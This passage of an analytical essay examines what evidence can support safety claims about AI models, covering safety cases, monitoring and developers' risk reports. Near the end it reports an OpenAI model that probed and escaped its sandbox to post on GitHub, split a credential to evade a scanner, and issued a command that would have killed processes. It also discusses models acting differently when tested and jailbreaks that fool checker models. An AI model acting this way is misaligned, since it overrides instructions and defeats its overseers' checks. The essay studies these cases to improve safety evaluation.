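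The worst results were for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the layer with the least overlap, roughly eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same when a single word was replaced, and about two did after a full paraphrase. For a similar tool on the newer Gemma 2, the figures were about fifteen and ten. Some of the change may reflect real changes in the model's processing, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21 percent of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff partly fixed the problem by training the autoencoder to cope with such changes. This cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 features. All the models are tiny by current standards, and the study doesn't show how well the tools would work on a frontier model.

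Barez and colleagues are more hopeful, but the limits they list matter most for absence claims. Researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often can't tell whether it is the only one. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, while deception or sabotage may unfold over thousands. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also describe the assumption that understanding models makes them safer as largely untested. They therefore make a stronger case that absence claims need mechanistic evidence than that anyone can now supply it.

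Since they accept that interpretability cannot yet fill the gap alone, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer backs a claim with three kinds of internal evidence, and an outside verifier tries to reproduce them inside secure hardware:

- a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question
- an experiment that alters the components thought to cause the behaviour, to see if it weakens
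- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training

The verifier would set minimum standards in advance and publish the outcome, even if the trial failed. The first two kinds of evidence are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, though the second only on a smaller scale. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

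The trial is sensible, but it would not test the claims that motivate it. It covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help with biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" does not have that form. A successful trial would usefully show that internal evidence can strengthen a claim about a specified behaviour, but it would not change the two "insufficient" rows of their table.

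Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that alarming signals from inside a model are unlikely to persuade enough people to take strong action, such as withdrawing it, unless the model has also done something recognisably bad. It adds that internal methods can still be useful for finding inputs that produce such behaviour and for helping people interpret it.

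That argument is about proving that a model is dangerous, and it doesn't follow that behaviour can prove a model safe. But it does suggest a risk in using internal evidence to support safety claims. Companies could publish reassuring readings and dismiss alarming ones as too obscure to act on, in which case the evidence could only count in a model's favour. A regulator could guard against this by having the developer state beforehand which reading would stop a release.

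### A drug, a diesel car and a memorised benchmark

Randomised trials can show that a drug works without showing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine also has many examples of mistaken explanations that led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Patients would have fared worse if doctors had insisted on a plausible mechanism and cared less about results.

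This is a good argument against a general rule that every claim needs an explanation. A drug trial can support claims about patients like those who took part, for the outcomes it measured. Trials of thalidomide in adults who were not pregnant could not have shown what it would do to an unborn child. Some language models also respond to signs that they are being tested, which a pill cannot do. The comparison with medicine works best for an assistant that behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is part of what the developer has to establish.

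Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official tests from cues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A regulator who judged by track record would have seen a respected manufacturer repeatedly passing a standard test.

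Yet researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem without reading the software. They put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Road tests are the right evidence for the claim that a car meets the limits in everyday driving, and that claim does not need an explanation of why the car meets them. Road tests cannot establish that a car contains no cheating software, because a car could pass if its software had classified the drive as a test. Inspectors would need to examine the code to support that claim, and they could expect to find any such rule written there. A language model might learn a similar rule from its training without anyone writing it, so inspectors could not find it by reading code.

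In the last case, two models each answer 90 percent of a mathematics benchmark correctly. One can do the mathematics, while the other was trained on the questions and answers and could solve only 60 percent of similar problems that were new to it. As Barez and colleagues note, even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score. Anyone who looks only at the scores must expect both models to do equally well on new problems, but how well they do depends on how they got those scores.

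A hundred new questions would be enough to tell them apart. The model that had memorised the benchmark would get about 60 right, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching 80. The developer could also search the training data for the benchmark questions, which might settle the matter without another test. Either way, the developer would learn why one score was misleading without examining the model's internal computations. Interpretability would be most useful if the training data were unavailable and new questions were too expensive to write.

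## Combining evidence into a case for deployment

Before releasing the chat assistant, a developer may have a clean benchmark, a replay of old conversations, an audit and some idea of why the assistant refuses, and must decide what these support together. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

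### What a safety case adds to the test results

A test report gives the result of one test. A system card collects many results, along with a description of the model. A safety case starts from a claim and has to show why the evidence is enough to support it, and on what assumptions. A developer can publish both a system card and a safety case for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, links to a separate report on the risk that the model will commit sabotage.

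Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI. They ask the developer to argue that a system has less than some probability, such as 0.1 percent, of causing a catastrophe in a particular setting over a stated period. The developer first describes the system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes the system must avoid. Next, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody will steal the model. It then divides the system into parts and estimates the risk from each part alone, then from several parts acting together.

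Clymer and colleagues compare the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or not the stealing kind (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means trusting the judgement of other AI systems). Tests can support inability and control arguments fairly directly, because testers can try to make the model cause harm with and without the restrictions. A trustworthiness argument also has to show that good behaviour will continue after deployment. Clymer and colleagues think that making this argument cautiously for advanced systems will probably take fundamental research advances.

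Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments to see how people build them now. Most cases for AI systems claim safety under stated conditions and rely on test results. Many leave out how independent or recent their evidence is, and at most a tenth of the studies link the claim to monitoring after release.

The reasoning in these cases is usually inductive, generalising from observed results. In one example from Lee and colleagues, two earlier versions of a language model have run safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. But the new version itself has only benchmark scores, so the argument works only if those scores track safety in use from one version to the next. Lee and colleagues accept that confidence depends on how well the tests represent use, and that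 induction cannot guarantee future behaviour.

The paper's own worked case draws too strong a conclusion from a small test. In it, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 percent with the AI and 3.0 percent without it, and anything under 5 percent counted as acceptable. If these are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid, and a true rate of 5 percent would still produce six or fewer inconsistent bids about 12 percent of the time. The results are compatible with the claim that the AI is no worse, but they don't "clearly show" it, as the paper says they do.

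### A small case for the chat assistant

Suppose the developer claims that, in the 30 days after release, fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests typed in English into its consumer app will get a harmful reply. The app has no tools, and the system prompt stays fixed. The developer draws 520 harmful requests at random from last month's conversations with the previous version, instead of using AdvBench. It replays them with the new version, and the judge flags none of the replies.

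| Step | Evidence | Upper limit on the failure rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 520 requests to all requests of this kind last month | No flagged replies | 0.57 percent | Staff can recognise the harmful requests in the records |
| From the judge's verdicts to actual harm | The judge caught at least 70 percent of replies that people had marked as harmful | 0.82 percent | The new version's harmful replies are no harder to spot |
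| From the replay to the next 30 days | For four earlier versions, the real rate was never more than 2.4 times the replayed one | 1.97 percent | The new version is like the earlier four in this respect |

The last assumption is the weakest. When OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying conversations, at least three of its 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 2.4. The record also covers only four earlier versions, so an observer who started with no information would give only a five in six chance that a fifth will follow the pattern.

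Clymer and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each part of the argument and combining them with the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). If the developer gives the three steps 95, 90 and 83 percent, each assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole argument has about a 71 percent chance of holding. The claim could still be true if a step failed, since the real rate might be low anyway, but the developer would no longer have shown it.

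Before release, the developer should also say what would make it withdraw the claim. The claim lapses after 30 days, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the system prompt or the tools. Staff could also read 1,000 randomly chosen replies to harmful requests each week. If more than 12 are harmful, that week's exact upper bound rises above 2 percent and the developer withdraws the claim. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to do this sort of monitoring, and regulators to revoke approval when new evidence undermines the case.

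None of this shows that the assistant is safe enough to release. If all 100,000 harmful requests a day came through the app in English, a rate of 2 percent would mean 2,000 harmful replies a day. That might be tolerable for crude jokes but not for instructions for making a nerve agent. Aviation regulators require worse outcomes to be less likely, and Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for AI. The developer would therefore need a separate claim, with its own limit, for each serious kind of harm.

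### Why clean results do not simply multiply

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant is unsafe. A safe assistant always passes the developer's tests, while an unsafe one passes each test 20 percent of the time. If two tests are independent, an unsafe assistant passes both 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that both tests use the same judge, which cannot detect politely worded harm, and that 15 percent of unsafe assistants cause only that kind of harm. Those assistants pass every test this judge marks. The others pass each test about 6 percent of the time, independently. Each test alone is as good as before, but an unsafe assistant now passes both 15.3 percent of the time.

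| Tests passed | Chance that an unsafe assistant passes | Probability that the assistant is unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Two, independent | 4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Two, same judge | 15.3 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Ten, same judge | 15.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Two with the same judge, plus a rough check by people | 7.6 percent | 0.8 percent |

Ten independent tests would reduce the probability to about one in 88 million. If the tests share a judge, the probability stays above 1.6 percent however many the developer adds. The rough check in the last row misses half of unsafe assistants, far more than any other test does. It still lowers the probability more than eight extra tests with the same judge, because people can miss things for different reasons than the judge does.

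The same problem affects safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe an AI agent whose actions two other models check, so that all three have to fail before harm occurs. If each fails independently once in 100 times, all three fail at once one time in a million. But if one attempt in a thousand uses a jailbreak that works on all three, that jailbreak accounts for nearly all of the risk. The models may also share training data, or the agent may find a plan that fools both checkers. Clymer and colleagues want developers to list such shared causes and argue that each is unlikely. They rate this argument as only moderately strong, partly because it is hard to know whether the list is complete.

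Outside replication would help, since another team is less likely to repeat the same mistake. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims need evidence organised as a safety case, and reports that none of ten alignment papers checked cited independent verification of their central claims. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result still makes it unlikely that independent checking is routine.

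If the assistant recognises a benchmark, a replay and an audit as tests and behaves differently than it does in actual use, the results of all three may also be wrong in the same direction. Changing the judge won't fix this. Evidence from actual use is valuable partly because it does not depend on the assistant mistaking a test for use.

### Monitoring after release

If the developer's staff read 1,000 random replies a week and find no harmful ones for three weeks, they have 3,000 clean replies and an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the rate of harmful replies, a twentieth of the limit in the case before release. The larger sample helps, and the developer no longer has to assume that the judge is accurate or that a replay resembles use. But the bound covers only those three weeks, and applying it to the next three assumes that neither the users nor the assistant will change much.

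A month without complaints is much weaker evidence. If users report one in 1,000 harmful replies, a month with no reports means there were probably no more than about 3,000. If they report one in 100,000, there could have been as many as about 300,000. The developer rarely knows which reporting rate is closer to the true one, and someone who wanted the harmful reply has no reason to report it.

Updates quickly weaken the evidence from earlier replies. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a web browser and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this has raised the failure rate to 2 percent. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.2 percent, and reading another 30,000 replies from before the update would not lower it. If the developer then read 150 replies from the updated assistant and found no failures, the chance that the update did this damage would fall from 10 percent to about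 0.5 percent, provided that an undamaged assistant would almost certainly produce 150 replies without a failure.

Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that the developer revises with every update to the model. The developer would compare the new version with the old one, check safety measurements against limits set in advance, and record which version each piece of evidence came from. This is harder for a company that builds its product on someone else's model, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

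Monitoring can also miss harm. Staff who sample only requests that look harmful will miss those written in cipher, and an automated monitor that uses the same judge as the tests will miss the same politely worded harm. Some harm happens after the conversation ends. Clymer and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages, so that a gradual rise in isolated failures shows up early. They warn that this may not reveal a model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, or many copies of a model that start to misbehave together.

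The risk also depends on how the developer responds to a warning. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's attempts to cause a catastrophe would succeed, that monitoring catches 90 percent, and that the other 8 percent fail unnoticed. If the developer keeps the system running whatever monitoring catches, 100 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of including at least one success. If it withdraws the system the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 percent. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model might learn from its unnoticed failures, so they suggest giving it practice attempts before measuring these rates.

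### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff after seeing it misbehave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of people inside the company used it under monitoring.

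In one incident, staff gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The challenge's instructions, however, were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then got out and submitted its work. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and said openly that this was the purpose.

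OpenAI says its existing tests had not captured these failures, and that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour. It doesn't name the tests, publish the model's scores on them, or say how long their tasks ran. Its account is therefore evidence that the tests covered too little, but not that their results were wrong for what they did cover.

It also shows that an old record can depend on an unstated assumption. Earlier models usually gave up when they met the sandbox's restrictions, so the sandbox appeared to work. Its clean record depended partly on those models not trying very hard, so the record stopped being good evidence once a more persistent model arrived.

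OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

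This supports the claim that the new system is better than the old one at catching failures like those already seen. However, OpenAI gives no numbers, and it had studied the replayed situations while designing the safeguards. Its judgement of severity is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and only a timeout prevented damage. The weeks without serious evasion are useful evidence to the extent that the new monitor would have detected any that occurred.

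OpenAI also reports that when models improved on the tests based on incidents, they behaved more safely in use. The figures would be good evidence that those tests predict behaviour after deployment, but OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Whether developers' reports make their case

By 2025, a common complaint about AI companies' reports on dangerous capabilities was that they gave results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that the company published for it. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. The conclusion may have been right, since answering questions well is different from helping a novice make a weapon, but OpenAI should have made that argument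 in its report.

Low scores need explaining too, because a model may do badly when its testers set the task up poorly. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with a better set-up, the model's score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. The model still lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests didn't support it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. To argue from low scores that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to assume three things:

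- It has thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not do the real harmful task by some other route.
- The testers got the model to do its best.

They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model, because testers can compare themselves with the likely attackers. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods that no human would think of. Predicting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

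Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and development of high-risk systems would stop if these were inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present, so applying the rule strictly would stop much current work. People who reject that consequence can still accept the disclosure requirement. If an assumption is unsupported, a regulator could make the developer narrow its claim, and halt development only for the gravest risks.

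Anthropic's recent reports partly meet these demands. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, with reviews by an internal team and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about sabotage as numbered claims. One claim covers what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and another covers what the company found when it assessed the model's alignment. This format lets readers see which evidence is meant to support each claim, which is hard to do with a list of scores.

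A clearly structured argument can still be unsound. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development is very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, is more favourable. It finds that report's evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in places.

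METR saw an unredacted version of the sabotage report, which the public cannot see. Anthropic says it removed text that was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the model. It let its technical staff and some outside reviewers see that text. There are good reasons for some of these redactions, but most readers have to trust the reviewers about whether the missing evidence supports the claims.

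Such reviews are also not guaranteed. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but hadn't done so. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may also overlook a danger that the argument never mentions. An inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, raised a similar worry about safety cases and proposed replacing them with "risk cases", which focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to consider both safety cases and risk cases. The developer would argue that its system is safe, a funded team of outside experts would argue that it is dangerous, and the regulator would decide after hearing each side respond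 to the other.
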